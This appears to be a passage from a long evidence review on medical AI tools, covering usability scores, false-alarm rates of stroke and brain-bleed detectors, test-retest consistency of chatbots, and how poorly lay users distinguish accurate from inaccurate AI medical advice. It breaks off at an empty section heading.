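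Usability scores are a poor guide to whether a tool is right, because the SUS doesn't measure correctness. *Accuracy, patient-perceived usability, and acceptance of two symptom checkers (Ada and Rheport)* compares the checkers' results with doctors' diagnoses for 164 patients at a German clinic. Rheport detected 53.7% of the inflammatory rheumatic diseases and correctly cleared 51.8% of the patients who didn't have one, where guessing at random would average 50% on both. Ada's first suggestion was not much better, detecting 42.6% and clearing 63.6%. The antibiotic assistant found the right section of the guide 83% of the time but scored only three points higher than Rheport for usability.

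Patients can also find a tool quick and easy to use without finding it very helpful. Patients who rated Ada and Rheport spent a median of 7 and 8 minutes on them, respectively, while those who had looked up their symptoms with an online search engine had spent a median of three hours. Yet 44% called Ada helpful or very helpful, compared with 40% for the search engine and 66% for Rheport. In *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, all 20 patients strongly agreed that the platform was easy to use, but only 12 agreed that the information it gave them was of high quality.

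### Ease, trust and intention

Cicin and Gürkan surveyed 414 Turkish physicians in 2023 and tested how strongly five factors were linked to trust. Ease of use had the strongest link, with a path coefficient of β = 0.277 (plausible range 0.172 to 0.383), followed by other people's approval at 0.237 (0.135 to 0.345). The ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be different in another sample.

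Physicians' expectation that AI would be easy to use had a correlation of 0.431 with their intention to use it, but the direct link between the two was only 0.058, which could be chance. Ease also had a small effect through trust (0.277 × 0.141 ≈ 0.039). Most of the correlation therefore came from other opinions that physicians who expected AI to be easy also tended to hold, such as that it would be useful.

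Most of these physicians had no AI at work and were guessing how easy it would be to use. Cicin and Gürkan also dropped their question about mental effort because the answers didn't fit well with those to the other questions about ease. Mental effort may be the part of ease that matters most with diagnostic AI, because deciding whether to believe the result takes effort even when running the tool takes none.

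Zheng and colleagues surveyed 247 clinicians at three large Shanghai hospitals between December 2023 and March 2024 about diagnostic decision support. They added a score for task-technology fit, meaning how well the software suits the work. Clinicians who thought the software suited their work also found it easier to use, and the link was strong (β = 0.692). This agrees with the complaints about retyping, since a tool that is easy to use in a demonstration is a nuisance at work if it is in the wrong program.

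As in Türkiye, the direct link from ease of use to intention to use was weak (0.108, with a 7% probability of a result at least that large if there were no link). But clinicians who found the system easy also thought it less risky (−0.377), and those who thought it less risky were much more willing to use it (−0.579). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of about 0.22, twice the direct one. This is plausible, because a doctor using a confusing screen may well worry about entering one patient's potassium under another patient's name.

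In the Shanghai study, Zheng and colleagues defined fit as a clinician's belief that the system would improve her performance at work, which is almost exactly how Davis defined perceived usefulness. The strong link they found from fit to expected performance (0.508) may therefore come partly from measuring the same belief twice.

### Can a tool be too easy?

Contrary to the technology acceptance model, Qi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Research on the implementation path of digital-intelligent healthcare*, found that people who considered digital healthcare easier to use were less willing to use it, once their other opinions were held fixed. They suggest that medicine has a "trust threshold", beyond which simplicity makes people doubt that a technology is reliable. If they are right, developers should stop simplifying at some point, and hospitals should worry about tools that look too easy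 to use.

Qi and colleagues surveyed the Chinese public, rather than doctors, on a broad subject that ranged from booking appointments online to AI diagnosis. They collected 456 questionnaires and used 340 in the model, after removing people who knew nothing about the subject. About 72% of those who remained understood it only slightly.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the coefficient is −0.245 in the abstract and the results but −0.405 in the conclusions. The direct link from usefulness to intention is also inconsistent, at 0.047 and not significant in the results but 0.462 and significant in the conclusions. The conclusions may come from an earlier version of the model. If so, modest changes to the model changed the estimates a lot.

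Qi and colleagues advise against overinterpreting the finding and suggest anxiety about technology as another possible cause. Their interviews don't support the idea that simplicity causes doubt. Doctors told them that older patients found digital devices cumbersome, and older people struggled with layered menus and small type. The model also didn't include a trust score, so it couldn't show that doubt was the reason.

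There is a simpler statistical explanation. When two scores are closely related, holding one fixed can reverse the sign of the other. Suppose that usefulness has a correlation of 0.85 with intention, ease has a correlation of 0.6 with intention, and ease and usefulness have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. People who find the tool easier are then clearly keener to use it. But with usefulness held fixed, the coefficient for ease becomes:

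β for ease = (0.6 − 0.85 × 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8²) = −0.08 ÷ 0.36 ≈ −0.22

With ease and usefulness as the two predictors, the coefficient for ease is negative whenever the correlation between ease and intention is smaller than the product of the other two correlations (ease with usefulness, and usefulness with intention). This correctly calculated coefficient describes people who find a tool easier than others who consider it equally useful, and they may be an unusual group. For example, a healthy 22-year-old might find the app easy but have no plans to see a doctor, while a 70-year-old with high blood pressure might struggle with the menus but use the app anyway because she needs it. Such users can produce a negative link between ease and intention even though the app's simplicity makes neither of them doubt it.

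The Chinese model shows signs of this kind of overlap. The coefficient was 0.934 from usefulness to attitude and 0.991 from attitude to intention, so people gave nearly the same answers to all three sets of questions. The plausible range for the direct effect of usefulness ran from −1.676 to 0.827, so the model could hardly separate usefulness from attitude. It also left out the path from ease to usefulness in Davis's original model, so it doesn't count any benefit of ease that comes from making a tool seem more useful. The negative coefficient was about four standard errors from zero, which makes chance a poor explanation, but overlap can also reverse a coefficient's sign.

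Holding other opinions fixed almost eliminated the link between ease and intention in Türkiye and Shanghai. In China, it may have pushed the link slightly below zero. A smaller study in Thailand, *Factors Influencing Health Workers' Acceptance of Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found a positive link among 89 physicians and medical students, which also counts against a general rule that ease puts medical users off. Overlap between ease and the other opinions therefore looks like the better explanation, though it is not certain.

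Qi and colleagues offer their data on request, so another researcher could test the two explanations fairly quickly:

- Calculate the plain correlation between ease and intention. If it is negative, overlap with usefulness and attitude can't be the whole story. If it is clearly positive, the reversal comes from what the model holds fixed.
- Refit the model without attitude, then without usefulness, and see whether the sign for ease changes.
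- Plot intention at each level of ease. A threshold implies that intention rises with ease at first and then falls.

An experiment would be better still. Researchers could randomly assign people to get the same advice from the same program through either a plain screen or a more elaborate one, then compare how much each group trusted it. They could repeat this for booking an appointment and for diagnosing chest pain, because simplicity is likely to arouse more suspicion when more is at stake.

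### Easy to use but not recommended

Ease of use doesn't guarantee that people will recommend a tool. The 142 physicians surveyed by Obuchowicz and colleagues rated their X-ray software higher for ease of use than for trust, but their willingness to recommend it correlated with usefulness (0.71) and trust (0.70), and only weakly with previous experience of AI (0.25). In a model that combined the factors, usefulness and trust each still predicted recommendation, and the team do not name usability as a predictor.

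A hospital that wanted these physicians to speak well of the software would therefore gain little by improving the software's screens, because the physicians already liked them, while their trust has far more room to rise. However, these correlations come from a single questionnaire, so common method bias may have inflated them.

Patients gave Rheumatic? a good usability score of 78, but they were not very likely to recommend it. Jakobi and colleagues asked them how likely they were, from 0 to 10, to recommend it to a friend or colleague. Of the 105 patients, 27 answered 9 or 10 and 43 answered 0 to 6. The net promoter score, which is the percentage in the first group minus the percentage in the second, was −15. Patients rated the clarity of the questions at 8.5 out of 10 but the program's usefulness for clarifying their complaints at only 6.3.

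The version patients used gave them a downloadable summary of their symptoms, but no diagnosis or advice about seeking care. Some of the 14 patients interviewed afterwards said the tool had made them more aware of their symptoms, and others noticed no difference. The summary might well save a rheumatologist time, but a patient who answers 76 questions and learns nothing new has little reason to recommend the tool to a friend, even if the questions were clear.

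## What makes a tool seem reliable and consistent?

Users judge a tool's reliability mainly by the mistakes they notice, some of which are much easier to notice than others. A false alarm interrupts a doctor, while a missed illness may stay hidden. She also has no reason to think about the healthy patients for whom the tool correctly raised no alarm.

### Eleven false alarms in twelve

Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 patients for a disease that 10 of them have, using a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

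- Among the 10 ill patients, the tool raises 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms and misses one patient.
- Among the 990 healthy patients, it raises 990 × 0.1 = 99 false alarms.
- The positive predictive value is 9 ÷ (9 + 99) ≈ 8%.

The tool correctly classifies 900 of the 1,000 patients, but a nurse who responds to every alarm finds no disease eleven times out of twelve, so she has little reason to call it reliable. On a ward where 300 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the same tool raises 270 true alarms and 70 false ones, so 79% of its alarms are true. Nurses on the two wards could disagree about whether the tool is reliable, and both would be describing their experience accurately.

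One hospital installed software to detect blockages in the brain's large arteries, which cause severe strokes. Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting*, checked its results for September 2021. Of 48 emergency patients, 2 had a blockage. The software found both, and its specificity was 92%. But only about 33% of its alarms were correct, compared with the 95–98% that the manufacturer had reported. About half of the manufacturer's test patients had a blockage, compared with 4% of the hospital's. The radiologists thought the software was inaccurate, and the hospital withdrew it.

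Scaringi and colleagues attribute the radiologists' opinion to a cognitive bias, the accuracy paradox, and recommend giving radiologists figures calculated for patients like their own. The recommendation is sensible, but "bias" seems a little unfair to radiologists who had seen two in three alarms turn out to be false. Whether the hospital should have kept the software depends on how the burden of false alarms compares with the benefit of the minutes the software might save in treating a stroke, and two strokes are far too few to judge that.

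### The brain-bleed detector

The 65 radiologists in Del Gaizo's survey had a similar complaint about CINA 1.0, which looks for bleeding inside the skull. Only 12 agreed that its false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. Twenty-two agreed that the extra time they spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits, and 7 said the software had reduced their reading time. In the free comments, 22 mentioned false alarms. One wrote "Please remove AI completely", although another thought the tool was great.

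Del Gaizo's team had already measured the same version of the software in the same network, which reads scans for US veterans' hospitals. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) covered 61,704 head scans from January 2023 to February 2024. The software raised 1,192 true alarms and 4,464 false ones, so 21.1% of its alarms were true. It missed 384 bleeds, for a sensitivity of 75.6%. Its specificity was 92.1% and its overall accuracy was 91.7%.

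A radiologist in this network would therefore meet a false alarm about once in every 13 scans and a true one about once in every 49. The software correctly flagged nothing on nine scans out of ten. The radiologists' complaint about false alarms was accurate, and so was their impression that the software didn't save time. On average, they took 9 minutes 40 seconds to read a falsely flagged scan, 8 minutes 38 seconds to read a clean scan that the software didn't flag, and 8 minutes 25 seconds to read a clean scan before they had the software.

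The extra minute on each of 4,464 scans comes to about 77 hours, though the software may not have caused all of it. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, list image artefacts, calcium deposits, old strokes and the effects of surgery among the causes of false alarms, and scans with any of these would probably take longer to read anyway. They also report that the software returned an error instead of a result on 5.5% of scans, and several radiologists in the survey complained that results were missing or came too late to be useful.

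The radiologists were less accurate in judging how well the software detected bleeds. Only 21 of the 65 agreed that it correctly identified most bleeds, although it found three-quarters of them. Yet 28 agreed that it rarely missed clinically important ones, which is a stronger claim. Perhaps the word "correctly" reminded some of them of the false alarms. The bleeds the software missed may also have been small ones that the radiologists considered unimportant. A radiologist who sees a false alarm every 13 scans and a missed bleed every 150 has much better evidence about the false alarms.

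### Why the detector did worse than its test results

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the detector in 2020. According to the clearance summary, which Innolitics republishes on its website, the manufacturer tested it on 814 scans, of which 31.3% showed a bleed, and measured a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 97.5%. In the veterans' network, only 2.7% of scans showed a bleed. The rarity of bleeds explains part of the gap between the test and the clinic, and the calculation for 1,000 scans shows how much:

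| | Bleeds | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's test | 313 | 286 | 17 | 94% |
| Same accuracy, network's patients | 27 | 25 | 24 | 50% |
| Measured in the network | 27 | 20 | 77 | 21% |

Even if the detector had performed as it did in the manufacturer's test, only half of its alarms in the network would have been true. The further drop to 21% comes mostly from its lower specificity on the network's scans. A radiologist who had read the clearance summary couldn't easily have predicted either part of the drop. The summary's table of positive predictive values starts at a prevalence of 10%, where 80% of alarms would be true.

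Del Gaizo's team used the radiologist's report as the correct answer, so they counted any bleed that the software flagged and the radiologist overlooked as a false alarm. The 4,464 false alarms may include a few real bleeds, which are the cases where the software would have been most useful. In the survey, 23 radiologists agreed that the software reduced their risk of overlooking a subtle bleed on a busy shift, but the 2024 figures cannot be used to check this.

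Four of the 65 radiologists in Del Gaizo's survey agreed that they looked less carefully at a scan when the software marked it negative. The true number could be higher, because few radiologists would want to admit this. Another 20 said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, so false alarms can lower a doctor's confidence in herself as well as in the tool. Among specialists in brain imaging, 52% thought the software wasn't worth the time lost to false alarms, compared with 24% of the other radiologists. This may be because specialists need less help finding bleeds.

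### How researchers test consistency

A tool can raise many false alarms and still be consistent, if it treats the same scan the same way every time. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren et al., 2025) uses two terms from the FDA's draft guidance on medical AI. Repeatability is agreement between results under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement under different conditions that the tester has chosen in advance. To test a chatbot, a researcher can ask the same question several times, reword it, or ask it again on another day, when the developer may have changed the model.

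The researcher then needs a rule for deciding whether two answers agree, which is easy for multiple-choice questions. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, asked each question in five wordings and measured consistency as the share of answers that matched the most common one.

Some agreement happens by luck, and many researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

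κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a triage chatbot recommends the emergency room for 10% of patients and staying at home for the other 90%. If it chose at random in those proportions, two rounds of answers for the same patients would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. If researchers observe 91% agreement, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A kappa of 0.5 counts as only moderate agreement on the usual scale, even though the answers matched 91% of the time.

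Free text is harder to compare because the wording almost always changes between answers. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that one small model produced a unique text on up to 99% of runs, though a program that compares meanings scored the texts' similarity at 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. Such programs are useful for large tests, but they can miss a small change that matters, such as "reduce the dose" instead of "increase the dose".

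In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), two respiratory physicians compared each pair of answers and counted them as consistent if a patient would do the same thing after reading either one. The answers could differ in wording but not in urgency or medication. This method is slow, but it measures the kind of consistency that matters to patients.

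### How much do the answers vary?

Xiao and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 the same 150 questions about breathing problems in early July 2026 and again about ten days later. They used the public websites, with a new conversation each time. They also judged whether each answer was clinically acceptable, meaning roughly that it was accurate, safe and urgent enough.

| Out of 150 questions | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
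|---|---|---|---|
| Same advice both times | 141 | 134 | 127 |
| Contradictory advice | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Acceptable answers, first round | 132 | 122 | 111 |
| Acceptable answers, second round | 130 | 120 | 108 |

ChatGPT-5.5's advice changed in a way that could affect the patient on 6% of questions, and Grok 4.1's did so on 15%. Outright contradictions were rare. A third of the questions described emergencies, a much larger share than in patients' usual questions, so the figures may not match ordinary use.

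The total scores barely changed between rounds, which makes the models look steadier than they were. Xiao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.59 for whether Grok's answers were acceptable in both rounds. That kappa implies that about 24 of its 150 answers switched between acceptable and unacceptable, although its total fell by only three. An older exam study, *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology* practice exam, shows the same pattern. GPT-3.5 scored 208 out of 335 on its first attempt and 201 on its second, but it changed its answer to 80 questions.

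How consistently a model answers also depends on the task. *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking* reports kappas between 0.72 and 0.84 when the two models took a laboratory-medicine exam three times. In *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0*, researchers asked an older model for treatment recommendations three times for each cancer patient. The median kappa was 0.51, and it was as low as 0.12 for one patient. The weaker agreement may reflect the older model, but advanced cancer also has many defensible treatments, while an exam question has one answer.

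Doctors also disagree with one another. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), models and physicians rated preventive measures for two imaginary patients. The physicians' ratings varied more in all four scenarios, with a typical spread of 0.77 to 1.39 points, compared with 0.40 to 0.55 among the models. A patient who asks two doctors may therefore get more varied advice than one who asks a chatbot twice, although she would probably expect two people to differ.

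A tool's answers can also change with the wording of a question. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) gives examples in which researchers rewrote a patient's message to sound more uncertain. A model then recommended too much care for a patient with stomach pain and too little for a cancer patient who found it painful to swallow. Most of the physicians gave the same advice for both versions. The language of the question can have a similar effect. In *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers*, researchers asked DeepSeek how much fluid should follow a dose of epinephrine given to a newborn. It answered wrongly all three times in English and correctly all three times in Chinese.

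Most researchers send their questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use a model, while patients use the chat window. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 health questions to the same OpenAI models through both channels. The diagnoses, tests and levels of care mentioned in the answers varied only slightly more between the two channels than between repeated runs on one channel. Length, formatting and the number of follow-up questions to the patient varied much more. API results are therefore a reasonable guide to the medical content of chatbot answers, at least when the chatbot knows nothing about the user. Pu and colleagues switched off memory and connected no medical records, and they expect these features to widen the gap.

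### Consistently wrong

Asking a tool the same question again can't reveal an error it makes every time. If a language model has learned a wrong fact so well that the wrong answer is by far the most likely one, it will usually give that answer however often someone asks.

Hariprasad found many consistent but wrong answers in small models that can run on an ordinary computer without an internet connection, which makes them attractive to rural clinics. The five models answered 600 medical questions, each in five wordings. Gemma 2 was the most consistent, with scores of 0.85 to 0.89, but the least accurate of the models that could follow instructions, with 33% to 44% of its answers correct. On 77 of 200 questions from the US medical licensing exam, it gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings. Llama 3.2 was less consistent (0.77 to 0.81) but more accurate (49% to 65%). A clinic that chose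 between the two for consistency would have picked the less accurate model.

Shyr and colleagues also found no correlation between consistency and accuracy, in a much larger test that ran each of 608 cases 100 times per model and prompt. Llama 3.2-1B, the smallest of their three models, gave answers whose meaning changed least across different prompts, but a doctor would be unlikely to choose it.

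Image-reading software can be even more consistent than a language model. Mellander, Hillal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of CINA® LVO artificial intelligence software*, tested a stroke detector from the company that makes the bleed detector. When they ran 60 scans through it a second time, all the results were identical. But among the 400 patients in the study, it found none of the 31 blockages in the farther part of one important artery branch, and none of the 20 in one section of the carotid artery, although the manual lists that section as covered. Running those scans again would presumably have produced the same misses.

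In Xiao and colleagues' study, however, the most consistent chatbot was also the most accurate. The two findings are compatible, because an accurate tool has to be fairly consistent when a question has one right answer. If a tool is right 95% of the time in each of two rounds, it must be right both times on at least 90% of questions, and its answers to those questions must agree. But a tool can also be consistent without being accurate, because it can repeat the same wrong answer. So a user who gets contradictory answers to such a question knows that at least one is wrong, but she learns very little about a chatbot's accuracy from getting the same answer twice.

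### Asking only once

A person who asks a chatbot a question only once can't tell whether it would give the same answer again. In a University of Oxford trial, two users who described nearly the same symptoms received opposite advice.

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask again, but the second answer is often no better. ChatGPT-5.5 gave an unacceptable first answer to 18 of Xiao and colleagues' 150 questions. Judging by their published agreement scores, about 15 of those 18 questions got an unacceptable answer the second time as well. Grok 4.1 gave an unacceptable first answer to 39 questions, and about 28 of those got another unacceptable answer. Asking twice would therefore have produced a better answer to about one in six of the questions ChatGPT first got wrong and a little over a quarter of Grok's, and the user would still have had to work out which answer was better. Asking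 again helps less with ChatGPT, the better chatbot, because a larger share of its errors are systematic.

### After a mistake

When users see a tool make a mistake, they can lose trust in it faster than they should. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their experiments, participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. Several experiments used forecasts of MBA students' performance based on their applications. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had just seen it forecast more accurately than the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

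The experiments explain why experience with a good tool can make people trust it less, but they don't show that every doctor who distrusts a tool after seeing it fail is wrong to do so. In the experiments, the model forecast better than the participants, so those who rejected it were likely to earn less. Nobody has shown that the bleed detector reads scans better than the radiologists who distrust it, and it raises nearly four false alarms for each true one, so their distrust of its flags looks fairly reasonable.

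Medical evidence of lost trust is easy to find. Scaringi and colleagues' hospital withdrew its stroke detector, and Obuchowicz and colleagues found that physicians who had reported errors by their X-ray software trusted it less. But neither these teams nor Del Gaizo followed the same doctors over time, so their studies can't show how long the loss of trust lasts or what reverses it.

Judging by the false-alarm figures, recovery would probably be slow. If an update halved the bleed detector's false alarms, a radiologist who used to see one every 13 scans would see one every 26, and she might need several hundred scans to be sure the improvement wasn't luck. If she had stopped looking at the flags, she wouldn't notice it at all. Once a hospital withdraws a tool, nobody there can collect new evidence about it.

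Letting people adjust a tool's output might help. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. But radiologists already have complete control, since they write the report and can ignore every flag, and that didn't make them like the bleed detector. In their comments, they mostly asked for fewer false alarms, faster results and a clearer indication of where the suspected bleed was. A hospital could also tell them in advance what share of alarms will probably be false, as Scaringi and colleagues recommend. Radiologists who expect four in five alarms to be false will be less disappointed than those who expect one in twenty, but they will still have to deal with the false alarms.

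### Substitutes for a track record

Few users see enough of a tool's right and wrong answers to judge its accuracy for themselves. Instead, they commonly rely on the tool's explanation of its answer, cited sources, official approval, colleagues' opinions and good writing. Some of these are better evidence of accuracy than others.

Cited sources topped the list when Elsevier asked clinicians what would make them trust AI more. A citation is useful to a doctor who opens it and checks that it supports the answer. As decoration it is worth much less, because the list can change almost completely from one run to the next. Pu and colleagues measured the overlap between the web pages that GPT-5.4 cited when they asked the same question repeatedly:

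overlap = pages cited in both answers ÷ pages cited in either answer

The cited pages overlapped by 17–18% on average. Each answer cited four or five pages, so two answers to the same question typically shared only one or two. Their medical content overlapped much more, at about 60%. Citations can change without making an answer bad, since many good pages explain the same illness, but the listed pages may not be the reason for the advice. Models also differ in how well they support their claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations, and GPT-5.4 scored far higher than GPT-4.1 mini on every measure in all three rounds. Readers can't see this difference from a list of links, which looks much the same under either model's answer.

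Regulatory approval gives some information about accuracy, though less than many people probably assume. The FDA (2020) cleared the bleed detector as "substantially equivalent", meaning it judged the software comparable to a product already on the market. The goal in the clearance summary was 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. From the clearance, a radiologist can infer that the software passed a test on some set of scans, but not how many of its alarms will be true in her hospital. In the veterans' network, its sensitivity was below 80%. The clearance covered moving urgent scans to the front of the queue and explicitly excluded diagnosis.

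In Cicin and Gürkan's survey, colleagues' opinions were linked to doctors' trust, but how useful an opinion is depends on what the colleague has been able to see. The radiologists were right about the false alarms and the lost time, so a doctor thinking of buying the bleed detector would have learned a lot by asking them. They were less reliable on missed bleeds. Similarly, if a colleague says a chatbot "has never let me down", it is sensible to ask how she would have noticed its errors.

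Good writing is the least informative of the four. Xiao and colleagues calculated standard readability scores from word and sentence length. Grok 4.1's answers were the easiest to read and ChatGPT-5.5's the hardest, but the order was reversed for accuracy and safety. The physicians who judged the answers gave ChatGPT-5.5 the highest marks for clarity and empathy, so by that measure the better-written answers were also more accurate. But the same physicians had judged the accuracy, and they may have found correct answers clearer because they could tell they were correct, which patients can't do.

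An AI tool's answers can also look different while their medical content stays nearly the same. When Pu and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 questions through the chat window, its answers were about 40% longer than through the API and had nearly three times as many headings for their length. Emojis appeared in 37% of the chat answers, compared with under 1% of the API answers. The medical content overlapped almost as much between the two versions as between repeated answers from one of them. With GPT-5.4, the pattern reversed, and the chat answers were plainer and less readable. A patient who found one version more professional would be responding mostly to OpenAI's settings.

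## Can lay users tell good AI medical advice from bad?

Lay people rate accurate AI medical advice a little higher than inaccurate advice, but the difference is too small to protect them from inaccurate advice. The evidence comes mainly from two experiments. In one, people rated finished answers without having to act on them. In the other, people used a chatbot to diagnose an imaginary patient, and researchers counted how often they got it right.

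### Rating one answer at a time

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and generated a second answer to each with the LLM GPT-3. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, giving 3 points for yes, 2 for maybe and 1 for no. The team classed the 56% of AI answers that scored at least 10 out of 12 points as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

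The team recruited 300 people online, about 100 for each of three experiments. Each person read ten questions, each with one answer drawn from a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They first said whether each answer was valid, then rated their agreement with statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

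| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would need to search for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |

In every row, people preferred the high-accuracy AI answers to the low-accuracy ones, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The gap in trust was 0.20 points, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1. Assuming ratings follow a bell curve and counting ties as half, a randomly chosen high-accuracy answer would get a higher trust rating than a randomly chosen low-accuracy one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People were also at least as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI answers as the doctors' answers.

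In one HealthTap question, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the usual treatment is to drain the air from around a collapsed lung. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. That answer sounds careful and reasonable to a reader who doesn't already know the doctor's.

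### How inaccurate were the inaccurate answers?

Shekar and colleagues concluded that people trust AI advice too much, but their data give some reason to doubt this. Physicians rated an answer "maybe" if it contained debatable information or depended heavily on the patient's situation. An answer with one yes and three maybes scored 9 and went into the low-accuracy group, although no physician had found a mistake in it. Some of the low-accuracy answers that people were willing to follow may therefore have been debatable rather than wrong.

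The four physicians also knew they were judging AI answers. In a follow-up, three of them rated the doctors' answers too, and again knew the source, while six other physicians rated both kinds without knowing the source. The highest possible accuracy score was 9.

| Average accuracy score | Doctors' answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who knew the source | 8.12 | 7.00 |
| Physicians who didn't know it | 8.24 | 8.11 |

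Physicians who didn't know the source found the AI answers about as accurate as the doctors'. The two panels had different members, so the first may simply have been stricter. But a panel that didn't know the source would probably have put some of the low-accuracy answers in the high-accuracy group, and lay people can't tell the groups apart very well if they are partly mixed.

The comparison with doctors has another weakness, because the doctors apparently wrote in a hurry. One reply, about how a football player should tape his fingers, is full of typos. People said they understood the AI answers better (4.58 for high-accuracy answers and 4.48 for low-accuracy ones) than the doctors' (3.97). They may have marked the doctors down for clumsy writing rather than for the quality of their medical advice, which patients mostly can't judge.

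### Labels and newer models

In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. They therefore needed a label to know the source, and in the third experiment the researchers assigned labels at random.

| Average trust rating | Label "Doctor" | Label "AI" | Label "Doctor assisted by AI" |
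|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| AI, high accuracy | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |

In this experiment, changing the label from "Doctor" to "AI" lowered ratings of accurate AI answers by 0.45 points and of inaccurate ones by only 0.16, a drop small enough to be chance. People rated accurate AI answers 0.46 points above inaccurate ones when they believed a doctor had written them, but only 0.17 points above when they believed an AI had. These results don't support the idea that AI labels bring trust closer to what each answer deserves. However, only about 33 people saw each label, so a larger study might not find the same pattern.

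Shekar and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 that predates ChatGPT. They expect their findings to hold for newer models, which can also produce false information in convincing prose. Later studies partly support this. Sun and colleagues found that readers trusted an LLM's text more than professionals' text, regardless of how it was labeled, but the study didn't compare good AI answers with bad ones.

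A study of ChatGPT-4.0 by Zada and colleagues comes closer. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes how experts and non-experts judged the same 94 answers to vague questions, like those people type when trying to diagnose themselves. Both groups considered 31% of the answers correct, and they agreed on only 34%. If each verdict was yes or no, non-experts guessing at random would have agreed with the experts about half the time. The two groups must have applied quite different standards, though the figures don't show which was more generous.

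Being unable to spot errors matters less as chatbots improve, because someone who believes everything a chatbot says will be right as often as the chatbot is. In 2026, researchers at Penn State found that chatbots answered general users' everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy, and ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to 132 of Xiao and colleagues' 150 questions about breathing problems. But users benefit only if they describe the problem well and understand the reply correctly.

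### Using a chatbot to decide what to do

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In late 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions they had in mind.

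The team assigned them at random to one of the LLMs GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. They could then follow the right condition from the model's answer to the user's:

| Share that included a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
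|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group did better than all three chatbot groups at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which implies that just under half of its answers included one. The four groups were about equally good at choosing a course of action. They chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the models alone and 20% for random guessing. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

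The fall from about 95% to under 34.5% probably exaggerates the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that lists several conditions has more chances of a match than participants, who named 1.33 on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer because the researchers asked both groups for the same thing.

### Where the right answer got lost

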